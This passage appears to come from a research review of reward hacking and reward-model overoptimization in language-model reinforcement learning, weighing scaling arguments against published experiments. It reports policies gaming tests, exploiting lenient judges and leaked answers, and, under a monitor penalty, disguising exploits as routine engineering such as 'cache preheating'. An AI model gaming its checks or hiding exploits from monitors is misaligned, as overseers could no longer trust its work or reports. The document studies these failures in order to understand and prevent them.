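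Even so, small penalties can help. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that a penalty of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking in an image generator and improved its final score on the main benchmark. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a penalty of just 0.0001 prevented this. But the model still hacked its reward. It sometimes left out the observations it was supposed to write before answering. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs just contained extra formatting tags.

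Penalty weights are not strictly comparable across systems, because systems scale rewards and KL differently. But if the formula applied directly, with a weight of 0.0001, a reward advantage of 1 would multiply an exploit's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$. A penalty this small may stabilize training, but it can't keep the policy away from an exploit.

Without a penalty on distance from the starting policy, training usually still limits the size of each step. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. This slows the drift away from the starting policy but doesn't limit how far it can go. The Bayesian reading therefore supports the view that training stays mild where developers keep a substantial penalty, but gives little reason to expect this of much of today's reasoning training.

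### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022) makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on the penalty, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He says that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and that this doesn't automatically give a policy the goal of getting reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he expects that reinforcement learning generally won't produce one.

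In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen the robot's habits of recognizing, picking up and throwing away trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but it has no motive to, because none of its past decisions were aimed at the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something other than trash.

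Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, goals or red things. He also notes that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself.

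Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best possible policy assume that the agent tries every action, which no real agent does, so they don't settle the question either.

If this view is right, a more capable policy needn't use its extra skill to look for higher scores. Greater capability would make it better at the tasks it learned without making it better at finding the reward's extremes.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of their environment, a narrower scope than its title suggests. These methods include PPO, so the argument still covers much of language-model training. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

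More importantly, a policy can hack a reward without having reward as a goal. If a coding model happens to write the expected test answers into its program and passes, the update makes that behaviour more likely. So the argument is a reason to doubt that policies will deliberately search for reward, but it doesn't rule out exploits that they find by chance.

The argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot. The robot's habits form before it learns about the button, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Some of its rollouts may therefore include reasoning about how the grader works. If those rollouts score better, training will strengthen that reasoning by the mechanism Turner describes. He accepts that this can happen in agents that already think about reward, and says he had not yet analysed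 what pretraining changes.

### Exploits in a larger model's starting policy

The penalty formula takes the starting policy as given, but a larger and more skilled model may start with more exploits. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example starts at one in 10,000 outputs instead of one in a million, and honest attempts still earn nothing. With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the exploit's odds by the same 22,000, but the exploit ends up in 69% of outputs instead of 2%.

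The proxy gap is much larger in the second case, even though defenders of the view are right that training applied no more pressure.

Their better reply is that larger models also get better at solving tasks honestly. Under a pass-or-fail reward, if the exploit becomes a hundred times more common before training while the honest success rate rises from 1% to 50%, the exploit's share of attempts after training only rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. The danger is greatest on tasks that larger models still can't solve honestly, because no rise in honest success offsets the more common exploit.

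### What would confirm or refute it

If training stays mild, a larger policy trained on the same tasks with the same reward and a substantial penalty should end with about the same proxy gap as a smaller one. The gap may shrink if the larger policy solves more of the tasks without exploits. KL and the rate of exploits should level off in longer runs. A gap that keeps widening with model size would count against the view, unless the larger models already produced more exploits before reinforcement learning.

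For a sharper test, researchers can sample the starting policy many times, measure how often each exploit appears and how often honest attempts pass, and use the formula to calculate the shares expected at the optimum. Exploit rates well above these shares would show that training amplifies exploits more than the Bayesian reading allows. The formula sets no such limit for runs without a penalty, so heavy hacking in those runs would not refute the claim about penalized training, though it would refute the broader claim that training stays mild at any scale.

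Hacking alone doesn't show what a policy is trying to do, so Turner's argument needs a different test. In this test, a trained model would have to choose between completing a task for no reward and getting the reward without completing the task. Turner predicts that it will generally choose the task. If larger models increasingly chose the reward after ordinary training, without being told to maximize it, this part of the case for mildness would fail.

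## The view that the outcome depends on whether rewards improve as fast as models

Both views so far treat the reward as fixed while the model changes, but developers rarely keep it fixed for long. They replace reward models, collect new comparisons and rewrite test suites, often using the same advances that made the policy stronger. A third view therefore accepts that training may optimize harder as models and runs grow, but holds that the harm depends on how fast the reward improves relative to the policy. If the reward improves fast enough, the proxy gap stays constant or shrinks.

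The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator alongside the policy, because a fixed reward becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs change. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) quotes Kenton and colleagues as finding that hacking of a judge (a language model that grades answers) "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

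Ways for developers to keep rewards improving as fast as models include building larger reward models, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, and repairing the environments in which it trains.

### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained one policy with 7 billion parameters against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

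The difference also appeared on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat answers with an optional correction for style. The policy trained against the 7B reward model did substantially worse with the correction than without it, so part of its apparent gain probably came from longer answers. The 72B reward model produced the best corrected score. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than the 7B model, but the choice of reward model changed coding results by no more than 1%.

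RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, gave little indication of this. It measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, and the 7B model scored 92.0% against 95.2% for the 72B model. As with the robot and the drawers, a good average score can hide the error that a policy will learn to exploit.

With the largest reward model, the NVIDIA team could also train without a KL penalty, but with smaller ones it needed both the penalty and rescaled rewards to keep training stable. A better reward can therefore partly replace the restraint described in the previous section. But even with a strong reward model, the team avoided prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, because they often made training unstable. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts at this stage lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%.

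The sweep used only one policy size, and the best reward model was about ten times larger than the policy. The sweep shows that reward quality matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a developer could build a good enough reward model for training its largest model.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied the size of the policy instead. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning benchmarks from reinforcement learning fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B parameters. They suspect that inaccurate reward models are part of the cause, which would fit this view. However, the larger policies may also have had less room to improve, and a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a wider proxy gap.

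### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also sample new outputs from the trained policy, ask people to compare them and fit a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward in place of human judges.

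In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The team then trained a new proxy on these choices and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round gold reward stayed positive at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over the rounds, but gains diminished after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

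Part of this improvement came from more data. The best reward models were trained on the comparisons from every round so far, so the fourth-round models had about four times as many comparisons as the first-round models. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also kept gold reward positive, which suggests that fresh data helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

The best results came from runs that reset the policy to its original starting point each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. An improved reward model may therefore fail to undo what the policy learned from a worse one. This is a problem for long training runs, which normally continue from the current policy.

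*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model during a single run. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. With a reward model that kept learning, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. Accuracy was about the same with the fixed reward model before the collapse, so the updates mainly prevented the drop.

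*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that updating can also fail, because the policy and evaluator may settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to see. It adds that a model that rewards itself often fails to become a reliable evaluator, so some outside human data is still needed.

### Repairing training environments

When the reward comes from a test suite, developers can close a loophole directly. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) automated this for a 4-billion-parameter policy. They first fine-tuned the policy on examples that included 3,000 hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 256 software repositories with eight kinds of weakness, such as tests that the policy could edit and files that exposed the expected answers.

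When a passing rollout looked suspicious, it kept its reward, but a repair model with 32 billion parameters wrote a patch for the repository. The system accepted the patch only if

- the task description and the existing tests stayed intact,
- the exploit now failed, and
- known good solutions still passed.

In the best-performing version, accepted patches also spread to similar repositories.

Lu and colleagues did not change the reward because punishing suspicious rollouts can teach a policy to hide its exploits. In a comparison run, they penalized rollouts that a monitor flagged after reading the policy's reasoning and code. The policy hacked about as often as it did without the penalty, but it learned to present its exploits as routine engineering. For example, it described loading leaked answers as "cache preheating".

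Over 160 training steps, 36.9% of rollouts were hacks without repair, compared with 0.06% with repair. The team then tested both policies on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open. The policy trained with repair solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% for the policy trained without repair.

Repairing each repository separately before training fixed only nine of the 256, because the starting policy had not yet found most of the exploits. Hacking was as common as with no repair. When the team copied patches across similar repositories before training, it fixed 192 repositories and kept hacking at 0.05%. So developers may not need to see every exploit in advance if one repair covers many environments.

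Late repair had the same weakness as late retraining of a reward model. When repair began only after a policy had learned to hack, the policy stopped hacking on the training tasks within two steps, but 86% of its attempts on new tasks with open loopholes were still hacks.

### Whether checking stays easier than doing

In all of the clearest successes, the reward depended partly on a model much stronger than the policy. The best reward model in the NVIDIA sweep was ten times the policy's size, the gold model used by Wolf and colleagues was 17 times larger, and the repair model was eight times larger. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use in this way.

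Longer tasks make this worse, because test suites and judges examine only part of the work. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that could interact, while one with 100 has 4,950. If the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features, the tests cover a shrinking share of these pairs. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, finds that agents of varying ability pass nearly all the visible tests but do worse on hidden ones.

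*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides the best numbers for this objection. Among 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, 22.4% had tests that accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. Against a stronger attacker, the figure was 57.8%. The same test suite may therefore look sound against a weak model but fail against a better one.

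Developers also tend to fix environments only after discovering flaws in them. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, describes audits of the environments before the run, but the developers still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. In one environment, the correct solution was available in the version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that searches for such leaks before training, but the developers also keep auditing throughout training.

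Some delay in repairing the reward is tolerable. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, hacking stayed at 0.38% even when they waited 50 steps before activating each patch, because hacking without patches rose sharply only around step 72. Developers need to find an exploit before it becomes common, which is easier than finding it before it first appears.

The main reply to the objection is that checking work can stay easier than doing it, even as the work gets harder. Lu and colleagues give an example with 32 repositories that had only two or three test cases each. Their system ran several passing programs on new inputs and looked for disagreements. If a task has one right answer, two programs that disagree can't both be correct, so the system can detect an error without solving the task. One program returned 1 for a family of numbers because 1 was correct for the two cases in the tests,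 and running it on the input 15 revealed the error. This method cut hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

Once an error is detected, repairing it requires a new test with the right answer, which Lu and colleagues took from a reference solution. Language models often write bad tests without one, and Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote failed on the correct patch. Training on such tests would penalize correct solutions. By running candidate tests to check them, Rajan obtained verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data. Automated repair therefore seems to work well when a trusted solution exists.

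Tasks that nobody has solved have no reference solution, so the trusted solution has to come from another source. Lu and colleagues also withheld the reference solutions and waited for the policy to produce rollouts that passed without raising suspicion. This worked almost as well, with 45.8% of the new tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, but it only works if the policy sometimes solves the task without hacking. In the run without repair, early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Checking a solution therefore probably stays easier than writing one for much of programming, but this advantage is least secure on hard tasks, where exploits appear first.

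### How much the reward has to improve

If the outcome depends on relative strength, a developer could keep the judge a fixed number of times larger than the policy. Wang tested this by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against several judges. In one comparison, a 3B judge graded the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge graded the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge was about six times as large as its policy and the 7B judge about five times, so the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to exploit its judge. Instead, it did so 3.5 times sooner. Late in training, the 3B judge accepted 86% of wrong answers and the 7B judge accepted 54%.

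This suggests that a judge's own accuracy matters more than its lead over the policy. But Wang had only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker. Even the 7B judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, so a check that looks easy can still fail.

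The reward may not need to improve everywhere. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4B policies against seven deliberately degraded rewards while an exact checker scored every rollout. Flaws that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm, but policies exploited rewards that were too generous. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that correcting only some of the known hacks can reduce hacking overall, if the correction also discourages the hacks it misses. A developer may therefore gain more from removing a few errors that make the reward too generous than from raising its average accuracy.

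As an illustration, suppose that the proxy gap is proportional to

$$\frac{N^a \, T^b}{M^c}$$

where $N$ is the size of the policy, $T$ is the length of the run and $M$ is the size of the reward model. If $N$ grows by a factor $n$ and $T$ by a factor $t$, the gap stays constant only if $M$ grows by a factor of $(n^a t^b)^{1/c}$. Say that a tenfold longer run widens the gap by half. If a tenfold larger reward model shrinks it by a third, the reward model has to grow tenfold. If a tenfold larger reward model shrinks the gap by only 18%, it has to grow about a hundredfold, and the developer will soon fall behind.

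Policy size may matter less than the race metaphor implies. Gao and colleagues' early result, that policy size made almost no difference, would put $a$ near zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the larger policies scored higher than the smallest with the reference panel and about the same with the weak grader. This suggests that the average gap between the two scores did not widen with size, even with a fixed reward. Wang also cites an unpublished study by Raychev and colleagues, who varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model on creative writing and found that the reward model's size mattered most.

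None of these studies varies policy size, run length and reward quality together, so they leave open this view's central question of how much the reward must improve to hold the proxy gap constant for a given growth in policy size and run length.

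## How overoptimization of a learned reward changes with size

Learned reward models are convenient for testing the three views because a researcher can change the size of the policy or the reward model and keep everything else the same. Gao and colleagues did this first, and their finding about policy size is still the main evidence that training doesn't optimize harder as models grow.

### Two curves for gold reward

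All the models were versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, fine-tuned on human-written examples of following instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The team sampled 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy and labelled the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as better. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

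One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a definition of a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold reward is an imperfect standard too.

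Results for single prompts jump around like this, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly it bends back down. Both values differ by method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes rather than deriving them from theory, and the second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

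The second formula also gives the point at which reinforcement learning should stop. Its slope is

$$R'(d) = a - b \ln d - b$$

which is zero when $\ln d = a/b - 1$. The peak is therefore at

$$d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{\,2a/b - 2}$$

Substituting $d^*$ into the formula gives a peak gain of $b\,d^*$. The gain falls back to zero when $\ln d = a/b$, at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The table shows the results for $a = 1$ and three illustrative values of $b$.

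| $b$ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain in gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

So a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak a long way. The effect is much weaker for best-of-n, where the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 only moves it from 1 nat to about 1.6.

In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the distance $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the curve can be read as gold reward over training time. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 lets a run go on about 65% longer before gold reward starts to fall.

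### Larger reward models

In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed, so the team could use one value for all proxy sizes. They interpreted $a$ as reflecting noise in the proxy and $b$ as mostly reflecting its errors on outputs unlike those it was trained on. If so, a larger reward model helps mainly by staying accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

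If $b$ does fall by equal steps, each tenfold increase in the reward model's size moves the peak farther than the last one did, as the table shows. This trend can't continue forever, because $b$ would eventually reach zero and gold reward would never peak. Within the range tested, though, the trend supports the view that rewards can keep up with models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the set-up with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In most runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters disagree about that often. Larger proxies again gave higher final gold reward.

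They also found a way to make the reward more robust with fewer resources. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differed. With best-of-n, both methods removed overoptimization. With PPO, both also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When the policy was rewarded for the plain average of the five scores, their variance grew during training, almost tripling even without label noise. This fits the idea that the policy moves toward outputs where a reward model's score depends on chance details of its training.

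### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons also reduced overoptimization, but they did not find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

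Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is a candidate for a given prompt with probability $p$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

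$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the most any policy could gain by moving $K$ nats, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are candidates for any one prompt, and they carry no information about answers that were never compared. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the average, so the most the data can help a policy gain is about this amount with $m \approx 2pM$.

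Once $K$ passes $\ln(1+2pM)$, moving farther can't raise this ceiling on true reward and may lower the reward itself. The safe KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons allow about 7.6 nats and a million allow about 9.9. In best-of-n, KL is roughly the logarithm of n, so the safe number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, from about 5,400 to about 54,000 in this example.

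To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the 0.6B proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gold reward from best-of-n sampling with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\ln M$ and 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. The exact shape is therefore uncertain for that proxy, although $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was more clearly the better fit for the two larger ones when the labels had no noise. Returns diminish fast under either logarithmic form, and in the theory with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

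The bound doesn't depend on policy size, so it gives no reason to expect a larger policy to need more data if it moves no farther in KL than a smaller one. But the data requirement could grow enormously if developers use the larger policy's longer runs to move it farther, since doubling the KL limit from 10 to 20 nats takes about 22,000 times as many comparisons. That figure is probably too pessimistic for reinforcement learning, where many nats come from changes that don't affect reward. The experiment also didn't train a policy, but only selected or reweighted answers from one fixed 4B model.

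The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance. Gao and colleagues worked out what happens under their own formula if the developer instead stops $k$ times along the way to train a new reward model on fresh comparisons. Assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that distances add up, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the peak is then $k$ times as far away, or at $k^2$ times the KL, so four rounds would put it at 16 times the KL. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, the gains had begun to diminish after the third round, so assuming constant coefficients is probably too generous. Still, collecting fresh comparisons each round seems to be a much better use of a labelling budget than collecting a single large batch.

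### A 6B policy against a 1.2B policy

To study the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues compared their 1.2B policy with a 6B policy, optimizing each separately against the 12-million-parameter and 3B reward models.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, although the larger one had been expected to overoptimize substantially sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had moved less far in KL than the smaller one.

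This result fits poorly with the view that scale makes training optimize harder, which predicts a wider proxy gap for the larger policy. It also fits poorly with a simple version of the race between policy and reward, because the two policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model, yet their proxy gaps did not visibly differ.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian view of reinforcement learning, in which training reweights the outputs of the starting policy. A larger policy would then just be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it was fine-tuned on, and training would reweight its outputs in the same way. The math assumes a KL penalty, which these runs didn't have, but they treat the penalty as equivalent to early stopping because it had a similar effect in this setup.

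The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a larger starting policy could also produce more of the answers that a small reward model scores too highly. The results suggest that this didn't happen between 1.2B and 6B parameters, but they don't show why.

Gao and colleagues warn that they tried only two sizes and might have missed a trend. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws may break down once models can. They also measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. If the larger policy was better at exploiting flaws that both reward models shared, as in the pothole example, gold reward would have gone up.

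### Four policy sizes and two kinds of judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) present the best challenge to this result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to write short stories. All of their models came from the open Qwen3 family. The reward came from judges that read two stories and named the better one. One kind of judge answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

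The gold judge was a 32B model trained on pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It relabelled other pairs of stories, and the team trained the smaller judges on those labels. Each policy then wrote two stories per prompt, a judge compared them, and an update made the winning story more likely relative to the losing one. This method, online DPO, also pulls the policy toward its starting point, with a strength that corresponds to the weight of a KL penalty.

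Every ten steps, the team saved a batch of stories. The gold judge later compared these snapshots in pairs, and the team used the results to rate each snapshot on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

Larger policies reached their highest gold rating sooner when they trained against a 4B judge that reasoned before answering. The second column of the table shows when each policy peaked in runs of about 460 steps. The third column shows how much higher the same policy peaked against a 4B judge that answered directly.

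| Policy | Step of highest gold rating, reasoning judge | Advantage of the direct judge at the peak (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7B | near the end | 113 |
| 4B | about 320 | 135 |
| 8B | about 130 | 302 |

After the peak, the results looked like ordinary overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Based on the gold judge's ratings, stories from step 320 would beat those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

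The 8B policy peaked earliest and highest of the four, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would still have preferred it. But training all four policies for the same number of steps would have damaged the largest ones most.

This pattern disappeared with a judge that answered directly. Larger policies got higher gold ratings, and the 8B policy peaked at step 450, close to the end of the run. The runs may have been too short to reveal overoptimization, so this doesn't show that larger policies are immune to it with such judges. In a separate comparison with a direct judge, weakening the pull toward the starting policy fifty-fold raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to about 1,120, so optimizing harder could apparently still bring a lot of real improvement.

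Judge size also mattered. The 4B policy that peaked around step 320 against a 4B reasoning judge kept improving until step 460 against an 8B judge and step 440 against a 14B one. This supports the view that the outcome depends on whether the reward keeps up with the policy. However, judge size wasn't clearly the dominant factor, as Wang's earlier description of the study suggests. In a fit across the direct-judge configurations, each doubling of policy size is associated with 176 more Elo points and each doubling of judge size with 136 more. Part of the policy-size difference is probably because larger policies write better stories even before training.

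### How far the early peaks can be trusted

Raychev and colleagues write that larger policies "may exploit a rewarder's weaknesses sooner", but stress that their curves don't identify a mechanism or prove that extra policy capacity is harmful in itself.

Alternatively, the 8B policy may have peaked early only because it moved faster. Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL, whereas the early peaks in Raychev and colleagues' study are early in training steps. If the 8B policy moved further in KL per step, it could have peaked at the same KL as the others, and the two studies would agree. In Gao and colleagues' study, the larger policy moved less per step, but that study used a different algorithm. Raychev and colleagues recorded KL, but they advise against drawing quantitative conclusions from the values, which were altered by processing steps they could not fully reconstruct.

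A proxy gap also can't be calculated from these data. The team fitted the gold ratings and each judge's own ratings on separate scales, so the difference between them is meaningless.

Each combination of policy and judge had only one run, and the ratings are noisy. In one comparison run, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps, so the exact position of a peak means little. The order of the peaks is harder to dismiss, because it runs in the same direction across the two smallest policies, the 4B one and the 8B one.

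A more serious problem is that nobody checked the gold judge's verdicts on stories written by trained policies. The judge agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories. In one setting with a direct judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. A human reader who saw more than a few of them would be unlikely to consider them the policy's best work.

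The gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family as the other judges, so it might share quirks with the direct judges and underestimate overoptimization in the policies they trained. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger judge compare the best stories from both kinds of training in two settings, and the policies trained by direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The contrast between the two kinds of judge may therefore be an artefact of the gold judge, and the interpretation of the early peaks partly depends on that contrast.

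The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct ones on fixed pairs of stories at every size. When used as rewards, however, they led to lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. This finding doesn't depend on policy size, but it matters when choosing a reward model.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that their smallest model overoptimized most, the opposite of what the first view predicts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In place of the true reward, they used how often GPT-4, a stronger model, judged the trained models' summaries better than those in the dataset.

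Their three training methods derive the reward from the policy itself rather than from a separate reward model. An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made that answer, which comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Training adjusts the policy until this implied reward agrees with the comparisons. Although the policy never samples new outputs during training, win rates still rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Many of the runs allowed to move farthest did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

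The 1B model reached much higher KL than the others under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization, and with one of the three methods it showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the implied reward the length of an answer alone could predict. Length predicted far more of it in the 1B model than in the larger two. It also predicted more in models that a strong penalty had kept close to their starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or one allowed to change only slightly, relies on simple features such as length, which then cause errors on unfamiliar outputs.

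In these methods the policy and the implied reward are the same network, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model. The result therefore doesn't show that larger policies exploit a given reward less. We would expect it if reward-model size matters a lot and policy size matters little, but also if both matter and the improvement in the reward outweighs the effect of a larger policy. Either way, the result is encouraging for developers who use these methods, because the reward improves whenever the model does.

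### What would settle the effect of policy size

The evidence on reward models is fairly consistent: larger reward models, more comparisons and more recent comparisons all delay overoptimization. The evidence on policy size is weaker. The cleanest comparison found no effect, and only one study found that larger policies overoptimize earlier. That study found this with one kind of judge, in single runs, and measured it against a doubtful gold standard. Between about 1 and 8 billion parameters, then, larger policies probably don't overoptimize a learned reward more as a general rule. This may not hold for the largest current models, which can reason about how a grader works in a way that the 2022 models could not.

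A decisive experiment would train policies from one model family at five or more sizes, from under 1 billion parameters to at least 100 billion, against the same few fixed reward models. Each size would need several runs, with no KL penalty and enough steps to take every policy well past its peak. Researchers would record the raw KL at each snapshot and express proxy and gold results as win rates against the same set of reference answers, so that the two can be compared. The gold standard would combine human judgments, on at least a sample of outputs, with those of a judge from an unrelated model family.

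If gold reward then peaked at the same KL for every policy size, with the same gap between proxy and gold reward, the 2022 result would hold, and larger policies would at most reach the peak in fewer steps. If the gap at a given KL widened with policy size, training would exploit the reward model more in larger policies, and the first view would be right about learned rewards. Repeating the runs with larger reward models would show how much the reward model must grow to cancel a tenfold increase in policy size, which is the number needed for the third view.

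## Whether more capable models exploit flawed rewards more

Flawed rewards can be written by hand as well as learned, and the best-known experiments on hand-written ones suggest that more capable models exploit them more. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, and in five of the nine the true reward fell as the networks grew. More recent results from language and vision models mostly suggest the opposite. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies count as an exploit and in whether a model could have earned as much reward without one.

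### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues ran experiments in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a proxy reward and then scored it on the true reward. They varied the width and depth of the networks so that the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

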